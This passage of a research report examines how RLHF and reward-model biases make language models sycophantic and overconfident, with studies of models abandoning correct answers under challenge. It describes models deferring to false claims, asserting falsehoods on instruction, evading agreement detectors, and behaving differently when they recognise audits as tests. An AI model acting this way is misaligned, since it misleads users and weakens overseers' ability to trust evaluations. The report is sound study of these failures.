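A stronger adjustment improved calibration further but slightly lowered scores on general conversation. Combining the two corrections didn't help. On the common-sense questions, the error rose back to 17.7 points, about the same as with ordinary PPO.

Leng and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of RLHF-trained models to this bias in reward models, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO reduced calibration error in nine of the 12 comparisons with the pre-RLHF model, and accuracy rose in all nine.

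Both corrections also depend on raters having preferred the right answer. Suppose agreeing with the Sydney user scores 0.5 without any stated confidence, correcting them scores 0.4, and the running average is 0.45. The adjusted reward would then encourage the model to be confident when it says "Sydney" and doubtful when it says "Canberra".

### Confidence and agreement in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models favoured confidence and deference. Four were recent models that scored near the top of a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa. The researchers expressed confidence in words rather than numbers, comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

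When both answers were wrong, the reward models scored the hedged one higher only about 17% of the time on average. When one answer was correct, hedging it made it beat a direct wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four newer ones, so better reward models weren't less biased against hedging. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test, a hedged correct answer lost to a direct wrong one more often than it won.

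To test agreement, Fein and colleagues added the user's own suggestion to the question, as in "I think the answer is...". They counted only questions that the reward model had got right without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it at these rates:

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Points lost by hedging a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 9.4 |
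| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 23.1 |

The two biases don't increase together. DeBERTa was the most sycophantic model and the least biased against hedging. But all five models showed both biases, which matches the assumption behind the invented weights.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining. For hedging, they averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They removed that direction before the model calculated its score. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

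The same method failed for agreement, because it also removed agreement with users who were right. On one set of reasoning questions, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion also fell, from 57% to 17%. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that much of raters' preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. For a reward model trained on such ratings, a user's opinion is useful evidence, so the bias is hard to remove without also removing appropriate agreement.

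These tests used short, formulaic answers and varied hedging and agreement separately, so they don't show whether reward models penalise a firm contradiction more than a hedged one. An easy way to find out would be to have each reward model score all four Canberra replies, and similar sets for other questions.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to correct several biases at once. It edits only the last step of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. It estimates which features, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, most influence the scores on a new dataset, and reduces their influence. Across five reward models, it improved accuracy on three tests of bias by 7 to 18 points on average.

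Correcting one bias at a time can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. Without a length penalty, the language model's confidence and accuracy stayed about the same, even though the reward model strongly penalises hedging. When the researchers added a penalty for long answers, the language model wrote shorter ones, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

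## What does training against that reward do to the model?

The invented weights put firm agreement only 0.1 ahead of firm correction, so raters would choose agreement 52% of the time. Training can turn this small lead into a much larger change in what the model writes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia calculate how large the change will be and when training will reduce agreement instead.

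### From scores to behaviour

RLHF raises the score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for straying from the starting model. If training did this perfectly, the probability of each reply would become

P_new = P_start × e^(score/β) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(score/β) over the starting model's replies, and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Training therefore reweights replies that the model could already write, and the weight grows exponentially with the score. A smaller β means stronger training. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of this quantity.)

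Suppose the starting model agrees with the Sydney user 20% of the time and firmly corrects them the other 80%. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the model ends up agreeing 40% of the time. With β at 0.02, it agrees 97% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any behaviour that a reply can show:

change in frequency = Cov(behaviour, e^(score/β)) / Z

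Here "behaviour" is 1 if a reply shows it and 0 if not, and the covariance is over the starting model's replies to one prompt. It is positive when replies that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

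where p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, M₁ is the average weight of replies that show it, and M₀ is the average weight of the rest.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always gives the same kind of reply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. If the model had agreed with the Sydney user only 1% of the time, the lead of 0.1 would raise that to 2.7% with β at 0.1. But a large enough lead can overcome a low starting rate, so with a lead of 0.5 the same training would raise agreement from 1% to 60%.

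When training is weak, the weights are nearly proportional to 1 + score/β, so the direction of change depends only on average scores. Agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. This mean-gap condition can give the wrong prediction under stronger training, because exponential weights favour the highest-scoring replies in each group.

For example, suppose half the starting model's replies agree with the user, and these all score 1. Nine in ten corrections are curt and score 0, while the tenth explains the mistake graciously and scores 3, so corrections average 0.3. With β at 2, agreement rises from 50% to 55%. With β at 1 it falls to 48%, and with β at 0.5 to 15%, because training makes the gracious corrections much more likely. Agreement can also rise despite having the lower average score, if a few sycophantic replies score exceptionally well.

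Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies, follows a similar formula:

change in frequency = N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

Best-of-16 sampling draws 16 replies from the starting model and shows the user the one with the highest reward. A reply at the 99th percentile of the starting model's replies becomes about 14 times as likely to reach the user, while a median reply becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size. If every agreeing reply scored 0.1 higher than every correction, best-of-16 would raise agreement from 20% to 97%, and a gap of 0.001 would have the same effect.

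### How raters' choices create the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, which is the score difference that corresponds to those choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds are 0.41 if 60% of raters choose agreement, zero if 50% do, and −0.41 if 40% do.

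The mixed-pair statistic is the average of these log-odds over the pairs the starting model would produce. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, this statistic equals the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies. A positive statistic therefore means weak training will make the model more sycophantic.

Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a negative statistic. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are well written and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the fawning reply's log-odds of winning are −4.6, which lowers the average log-odds to −0.09, so very weak training would make the model agree slightly less.

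This exception matters less in practice than it might seem, because under stronger training the model can drop the fawning replies and keep the well-written ones. In this example, agreement starts to rise once β falls below about 10, and would go from 50% to 57% with β at 1.

Raters' choices also predict the reward model's scores less reliably when no set of scores can reproduce those choices, as with the two groups of raters who ranked the Canberra replies differently. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies where the mixed-pair statistic is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They also prove that a large enough statistic guarantees a positive gap. For example, if all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.22 is enough. That corresponds to raters choosing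 agreement about 56% of the time.

The statistic measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive both for users who support a policy and for users who oppose it. A developer therefore can't remove the bias just by collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides.

### Raters who write their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest the statistic might be positive because raters want to spare the user embarrassment, or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second possibility, they conjecture that raters who judge replies to their own prompts make models more sycophantic than independent raters do, but they have not tested this.

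To illustrate how large the difference could be, suppose, with invented numbers, that raters who think Sydney is the capital choose the agreeing reply 90% of the time and other raters choose it 20% of the time. If only one independent rater in ten shares the mistake, independent raters as a group choose the agreeing reply 27% of the time, for log-odds of −1.0. Users who sincerely wrote the false claim choose it 90% of the time, for log-odds of 2.2. In this example, using independent raters instead of these users would reverse the sign of the statistic.

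If 60% of strangers share a user's misconception, independent raters would still choose the reply that agrees with the user 62% of the time, so having someone else judge the replies helps most with unusual mistakes. It also helps less if raters mainly want to spare the user's feelings, because strangers can want that too.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to study sycophancy. In some prompts, the user asks a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's earlier answer by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

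For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies under a hidden instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user. They scored all 128 with three open reward models, which were trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they suggested one at the start. Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, and training should make the model less sycophantic on those. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the size of the score gaps and how often the starting model agrees.

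This fits the mixed results of Yang and colleagues, who found that preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score. They applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different model that had not been through RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the replies, so a pattern like this was likely. But the test does show that score gaps measured on instructed replies also predict results when a model answers without those instructions.

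A PPO-trained version of the same starting model was also more sycophantic than the original. This is weaker evidence for the theory because the researchers compared two existing public models instead of training one against a reward whose gaps they had measured.

The hidden instructions may also have changed more than whether the replies agreed with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may give higher scores to assertive or encouraging replies, and that the instruction to agree may have produced more of them. Part of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for confidence. They also did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts contain no false claim to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

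### Applying the theorem to confidence

The covariance formula holds for any behaviour, including sounding firm. Shapira and colleagues apply it only to agreement, so the following calculations are this report's extension of their theorem.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the Sydney user 20% of the time, and half its replies of each kind are firm. The four replies have the scores from the invented weights: 1.1 for firm agreement, 1.0 for firm correction, 0.5 for hedged agreement and 0.4 for hedged correction. Training changes their frequencies as follows:

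| Reply | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm agreement | 10% | 14% | 28% | 40% |
| Firm correction | 40% | 51% | 67% | 59% |
| Hedged agreement | 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hedged correction | 40% | 28% | 3% | 0.1% |

Confidence grows much faster than agreement, because firm replies score 0.6 higher than hedged ones, while agreement scores only 0.1 higher than correction. Firm corrections become more common at first, as training removes hedges, and then less common as the model agrees more often. A developer who trained only lightly might conclude that training was making the model more willing to disagree firmly with users.

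The model also becomes overconfident. At the start, half its replies are firm, and 80% of those are right. With β at 0.1, nearly all its replies are firm, and only about 60% of those are right.

The table assumes that the starting model is equally firm whether it agrees or disagrees. But a polite model might hedge its corrections more than its agreement, and then a preference for confidence can produce sycophancy by itself. Suppose 80% of the model's agreeing replies are firm but only 20% of its corrections are, and the reward gives 0.6 for firmness and nothing for agreement or truth. With β at 0.1, agreement rises from 20% to 50%, because training favours firm replies and half of the starting model's firm replies agree with the user.

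If the reward also gave 0.2 for truth, firm correction would score highest. Agreement would still rise at first, to 24% with β at 0.2, before falling to 12% with β at 0.1. Most of the starting model's replies are hedged corrections, and training first replaces some of these with firm replies of both kinds. Agreement falls only once training is strong enough to make firm corrections much more common than firm agreements. A trained model's behavior therefore depends on how often the starting model firmly disagrees, as well as on which reply scores highest.

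### A penalty on agreement with false claims

To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim:

corrected score = score − λ × A

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user's false claim and 0 otherwise. Prompts without a false claim keep their ordinary scores. The smallest penalty that prevents any increase is

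λ = β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

where M₁ and M₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. If the result is negative, training already reduces agreement and λ is zero.

For the four replies in the table, λ is 0.1 for every value of β, exactly cancelling agreement's lead. The trained model then agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. Among models that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model, it is provably the closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced, so the penalty changes as little else as possible.

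It also does not prevent overconfidence. With β at 0.1, nearly all the agreeing replies would still become firm. The share of replies that firmly tell the user the capital is Sydney would double, from 10% to 20%, with no increase in total agreement.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement may still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

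Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that looks for signs of agreement in a model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutral replies are hard to distinguish from mild endorsements, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. For example, the model might replace "You're right" with "Many people would choose Sydney", which encourages the same mistake without openly agreeing.

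The developer also has to know which claims are false. Otherwise, the penalty would discourage agreement with true claims too, as happened when Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' bias towards users' suggestions.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N selection in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also reports that penalising sycophancy made models less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

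### What the theory leaves out

The theory assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited comparisons, and training stops before the optimum or finds replies that exploit errors in the scores. The covariance formula still gives the direction in which a given reward pushes the model, but the percentages in the examples aren't forecasts.

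The analysis is also limited to agreement with false claims. It doesn't address how much praise a weak novel deserves, or when sympathy for a user's feelings becomes sycophantic.

The theory is also limited because it treats each prompt separately, while a real model generalises from one prompt to another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO made OLMo 3, an open model, abandon correct answers under challenge 32% of the time, up from 12%, although the researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data.

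In half the pairs in that dataset, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs with the labels reversed, the rate of giving way fell to 0.6%. A model can therefore become more sycophantic even if no rater chose agreement over correction.

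The theory also takes the starting model's behaviour as given. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models already defer to claims in a prompt after pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn to predict text. The tendency to give way to a bare objection mostly appears later. By the time RLHF begins, a model may already have learned some of this behaviour by imitating example answers.

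## How do trained models behave when they are challenged?

A model trained on the invented weights would state firmly that Australia's capital is Canberra, then switch to Sydney as soon as the user insisted on it. Some real models behave much like this. How readily they switch depends on the model, what the challenge contains, and whether the model can see its first answer.

### Contrary advice after a first answer

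Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave language models questions with two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After a model had chosen, a second message described an adviser, supposedly another language model that had answered the same question. The message gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%, and said that the first model could change its answer. The researchers made up the adviser so that they could control its answers and its accuracy.

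The researchers also varied the adviser's answer, which could agree with the model's first answer, disagree with it, or be blanked out. They either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Replacing it hides the answer because the model, unlike a person, has no memory of what it said outside the text it receives. With six levels of accuracy, this made 36 versions of each question. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in every version.

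The researchers did not ask the models how sure they were. Before a model writes "a" or "b", it gives each option a raw score called a logit, and a formula turns the two scores into probabilities:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ = logit of a − logit of b

With T at 1, a difference of 3.3 gives 96%. The researchers tested Gemma on 40,000 separate questions and found that a T of 3.3 best matched its confidence to its accuracy. At that T, the same difference gives only 73%, so Gemma's unadjusted probabilities were far too extreme. After the adjustment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about nine percentage points.

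Users cannot see this kind of confidence, because the model writes "My answer is b" whether it gives b a probability of 55% or 99%.

### How far should the advice have moved the model?

Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would produce. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is b rather than a, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. The chance that b is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance that b is wrong and the adviser right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Confidence in b should fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and the model should keep its answer. If the adviser says b instead, confidence should rise to 90%.

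When the first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In the example, the 17-point drop would become 43 points, leaving the model 37% sure of b, so it would switch. When the adviser agreed, the change was about 1.1 times the right size.

An ideal reasoner would change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually followed an adviser who was no better than guessing unless its own confidence was above 77%. The threshold was 92% for an adviser who was right 60% of the time and 96% for one who was right 70% of the time.

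The results were very different when Gemma could see its first answer. This table gives its final confidence in that answer, minus the ideal, in percentage points:

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agreed | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagreed | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Seeing its own first answer made Gemma overconfident by 21 points, though that answer gave it no new information. In the 12,000 trials where Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed its own, although roughly a quarter of its first answers were probably wrong.

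This boost partly offset the overreaction to disagreement. After the researchers accounted for the boost, Gemma still reacted about twice as strongly as it should have to contrary advice when its first answer was visible. But it ended up slightly too confident in that answer, and switched in only 39% of these trials, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden.

In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answers are visible, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what users would see. With a visible answer, GPT-4o gave way far more often than the other models when the adviser disagreed:

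| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Final confidence minus ideal, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −25.0 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

GPT-4o comes closest to giving a confident answer and then abandoning it when challenged. When it could see its first answer and the adviser gave no answer, its confidence was 14 points too high and it changed its answer only 0.7% of the time. When the adviser disagreed, it switched in 84% of trials, and its confidence in its first answer ended up 25 points too low. The two Gemma models and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, usually kept their first answer when they could see it. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all.

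These comparisons are rougher than the main Gemma results. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma answered 500 questions in each version, while o1-preview answered only 150. The two OpenAI models also got harder questions, because GPT-4o had answered 93% of the originals correctly. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI doesn't give access to its logits.

### Why did seeing its own answer matter?

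To test whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying.

In another version, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that Gemma did not have to rely on what it had learned in training. It still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (17% against 33%). Showing the answer had this effect only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed it to another language model, Gemma changed it 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% of the time when it was hidden.

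### Does deference to the user explain the switching?

The contrary answer in these trials came from an adviser that was another language model. The user expressed no opinion about the latitude, so switching answers would not have meant agreeing with the user. A tendency to agree with users therefore cannot directly explain why the models gave the adviser so much weight.

Preference training could indirectly explain why a model gives way to a contrary answer from another agent. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may encourage models to defer too much to other agents as well as to users. The user also chose to relay the contrary answer, and people who do that in conversation often mean that the first answer looks wrong.

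Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, partly because the models overreacted to disagreement but hardly at all to agreement, and they expect a sycophantic model to overreact to both. This argument is not decisive, since a model that just avoids contradicting others has nothing to change when the adviser agrees. They also point out that the models switched answers less when they were more confident. But that also fits sycophancy as Shapira and colleagues describe it, because they expect training to have little effect on agreement when a model is confident in its own knowledge.

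Their best argument comes from the trials in which the model could see its own answer. A tendency to agree with others can't explain why a model becomes more confident in an answer when it sees that the answer is its own. At least one other process must be involved, one that makes the model less likely to give way.

A direct test would attribute the same contrary answer to the user in half the trials and to another model in the rest. If models switched to that answer more often when it came from the user, the difference would show how much they defer to users in particular. Kumaran and colleagues also propose running their experiment on models trained without RLHF.

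### "Are you sure?"

A challenge can also question a model's answer without suggesting another. In the FlipFlop experiment, from *Are You Sure?* (Laban and colleagues, 2023), a simulated user gave a model a classification task, then challenged its answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?" If the model said yes, that counted as keeping its first answer. If its reply contained no clear answer, the user asked for a final one. The challenge made models change their answers, and their accuracy fell.

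The fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that models were more likely to change right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 two-option questions right and then changes 20 answers at random. It would lose about 16 right answers and fix about four wrong ones, so its score would fall to about 68.

*Not One Belief* (2026) counts the correct answers that models abandon separately from the wrong ones they fix. Challenges with no content, such as "Are you sure?", led models to abandon correct answers, but neither these challenges nor repeating the question led them to fix wrong ones. A model that started with 80 right answers, lost 16 and fixed none would end with 64. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way for a user who doesn't know the capital of Australia to check a model's answer, because it can make the model abandon "Canberra" but won't lead it to correct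 a wrong answer such as "Sydney".

The wording of the challenge seems to matter. Gemma never changed a visible answer when Kumaran and colleagues told it only that it could. "Are you sure?" may have a different effect because it suggests that the user has doubts, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

### Users who keep objecting

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong et al., 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 conversations in which the user challenges or questions the model over five turns. Some are debates about a position the researchers assign to the model. Others involve stereotypes or questions with a false premise, like the one about reaching the national parliament in Sydney.

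GPT-4o labels each reply as supporting the model's position, opposing it or neutral. The benchmark then records the turn in which the model first abandons its position and how many times it changes sides. If a model answers "Canberra" in the first two turns, "Sydney" in the third and "Canberra" in the fourth, its first flip is at turn three and it has flipped twice.

In the debates, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement. A real user would probably respond to what the model had just said. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns in which each new challenge responds to the model's previous reply. If the model explains that Sydney is only the largest city, the next objection can address that explanation, which makes it harder for the model to repeat the same reply.

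*FIGS* (2026) points out that users in SYCON-Bench never give the model a valid reason to change its position, so every change counts as a failure. A model that ignored everything users said would get a perfect score, however long the conversation.

### Bare objections, reasons and users who are right

A test can separate these cases only if it varies what the user offers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses six kinds of rebuttal, built from the output of a second language model that disagrees with the first. In three, the user presents all of the second model's reasoning, part of it, or only its answer. The other three are more casual: "Are you sure?", a more assertive objection, and a short remark about the first point where the two arguments differ, such as "Isn't X actually Y?"

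Unlike "Are you sure?", a question such as "Isn't the national parliament in Sydney?" contains a claim that the model can check. If the claim is false, the model should correct it and keep its answer.

A user's detailed reasoning can mislead a model as well as inform it. An earlier study, summarised in *Not One Belief*, found that ChatGPT often could not defend a correct answer against invalid arguments. A model that changes its answer whenever the user gives a reason would therefore still be unreliable, so researchers need to test how models respond to good and bad reasons separately.

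Overcorrection is the opposite failure, in which a model rejects a user who is right. *FIGS* separately requires a model to hold firm against an objection with no content and to update on a valid reason, so a stubborn model can pass the first requirement and fail the second. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work on this problem, including the paper *Sycophancy suppression can impair rational updating* and SycoBench-600, a benchmark that measures both sycophancy and how selectively models accept corrections.

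Several results suggest that overcorrection is a risk. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 12B gave too much weight to contrary advice, but seeing its own first answer raised its confidence so much that it still ended up slightly overconfident in that answer. *Not One Belief* found that models kept wrong answers when the user objected without offering another. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's bias towards incorrect suggestions, it became much less likely to accept correct ones.

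The same model could abandon right answers under a bare objection and keep wrong ones, as *Not One Belief* describes. Making it more stubborn would reduce only the first problem.

### Firm agreement and weak corrections

Models also agree with users' errors when they haven't already given an answer. *Not One Belief* summarises a study in which models agreed with plainly false arithmetic, and Cheng and colleagues found GPT-4o siding with people whom a Reddit forum had judged in the wrong. This kind of agreement is well documented, but a count of how often models agree doesn't distinguish "You may be right" from "You're right, the capital is Sydney", so it doesn't show how firmly they agree.

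Kumaran and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence about firmness. Their latitude questions had only two options, so a model that is 25 points too doubtful about its first answer is also 25 points too confident in the adviser's. When GPT-4o switched to the adviser's answer, it therefore tended to become too sure of that answer instead of reasonably doubtful. These results concern the model's internal probabilities, and its wording might have been more cautious in an ordinary conversation.

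A model can also keep the right answer but hedge it so heavily that the user misses the correction. Zhou and colleagues found that people rarely relied on hedged answers. They did not test people who had already stated a wrong answer, but the same may be true of them. Someone who believes that Australia's capital is Sydney might read "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain" and see no reason to change their mind.

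Tests that record only the final answer would count that reply as a success. In their experiment, Laban and colleagues could extract an answer from more than 95% of first replies but only 82% of replies to the challenge, so they had the user ask again. The unclear replies may have included heavily hedged answers, apologies and requests for more information.

Hedging can also build up over a conversation. A model might first say "The capital is Canberra", then add that many people think of Sydney as the main city, and later say that the answer depends on what the user means by "capital". *FIGS* criticises SYCON-Bench for judging each reply separately, because this can miss a model that gradually gives way without openly changing its answer. Researchers could test whether users notice a correction hedged in this way by asking them at the end what they think the capital is.

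### Current models

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested are now old, so GPT-4o's 84% is not a reliable estimate for current ones. More recently, Blank and colleagues measured 32% for OLMo 3, which shows that preference training can still produce models that abandon correct answers when challenged.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports problems related to both demands. The model was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew was false, if it judged that the falsehood would cause little harm. A system prompt usually comes from an app's developer, so this is deference to an instruction rather than to a user's mistaken belief. A model could obey such instructions and still correct a user who was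 wrong.

When it had no sources to consult, the same model declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Answering more questions made the model seem more knowledgeable without making it more reliable overall. These scores don't measure how firmly it worded its wrong answers.

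The next version, Mythos 5.2, was released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to help design biology projects. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended to overestimate how new small variations on existing work were. Factual quizzes would miss this form of overconfidence, which could also please a user who hoped their idea was original. The exercise can't show whether the model was flattering the teams or just judging novelty badly.

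OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) organises its results differently. Its chapter on hallucinations includes the model's performance in cases that users had flagged, and its chapter on alignment covers deception in coding and when a search tool is broken. Neither chapter has a section headed "sycophancy". Deception and sycophancy can overlap, as when a model tells a user that faulty code works, but a model can also give way to a mistaken user without trying to deceive anyone.

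None of these results shows how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra abandons a right answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Another general weakness of developers' own tests of such behaviour is that models may recognise them as tests. Anthropic measures behaviour partly through an automated audit in which one AI model probes another in simulated situations and a third scores the result. The audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 sessions. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on which situations the audit includes.

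*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, which found that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that Anthropic has said little about the size or direction of this effect. A model that recognises a simulated user might hold firm in the audit but give way to a real user.

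## How much of this behaviour comes from human raters?

A model that gives way when challenged may have learned this from human raters, but it also learns from internet text, example answers, AI judges and tests with answer keys. Information about the user can also affect its replies. Researchers can separate some of these influences by testing a model after each training stage, or by changing one stage and keeping the others the same.

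### Before preference training

Human raters play no part in pretraining, but pretrained models already respond to other people's claims. Yao and colleagues tested 13 open models from five lineages, where a lineage is a pretrained model and the versions that developers trained from it. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much the claim weakened the model's preference for its own answer.

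A professor's claim influenced pretrained models more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons between claims for each lineage on each of four datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had more influence on both the pretrained and released versions. Some of this influence wasn't deference, because just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

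Pretrained models were much better than released models at keeping a correct answer when challenged. Yao and colleagues had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Of the three pretrained models they could test this way, two abandoned at most about 20% of their correct answers at any level of certainty, and the third exceeded 20% only on the answers it was less sure of. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of and 6% to 52% of those they were most sure of.

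This change began during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give way less often and OLMo 2 more often.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that many models give way to the user even earlier. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from 30 lineages on moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and then had the user disagree with it. To measure the effect of the disagreement, they took how often the model switched its verdict after the user disagreed and subtracted how often it switched after a neutral remark.

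In OLMo 3 7B, the user's contrary opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to switch at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The next stage added examples of instructions and answers, and the effect was 59 points after 2,000 steps. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 points to 27. Across 29 lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points between the pretrained model and the released one, falling in some and rising in others.

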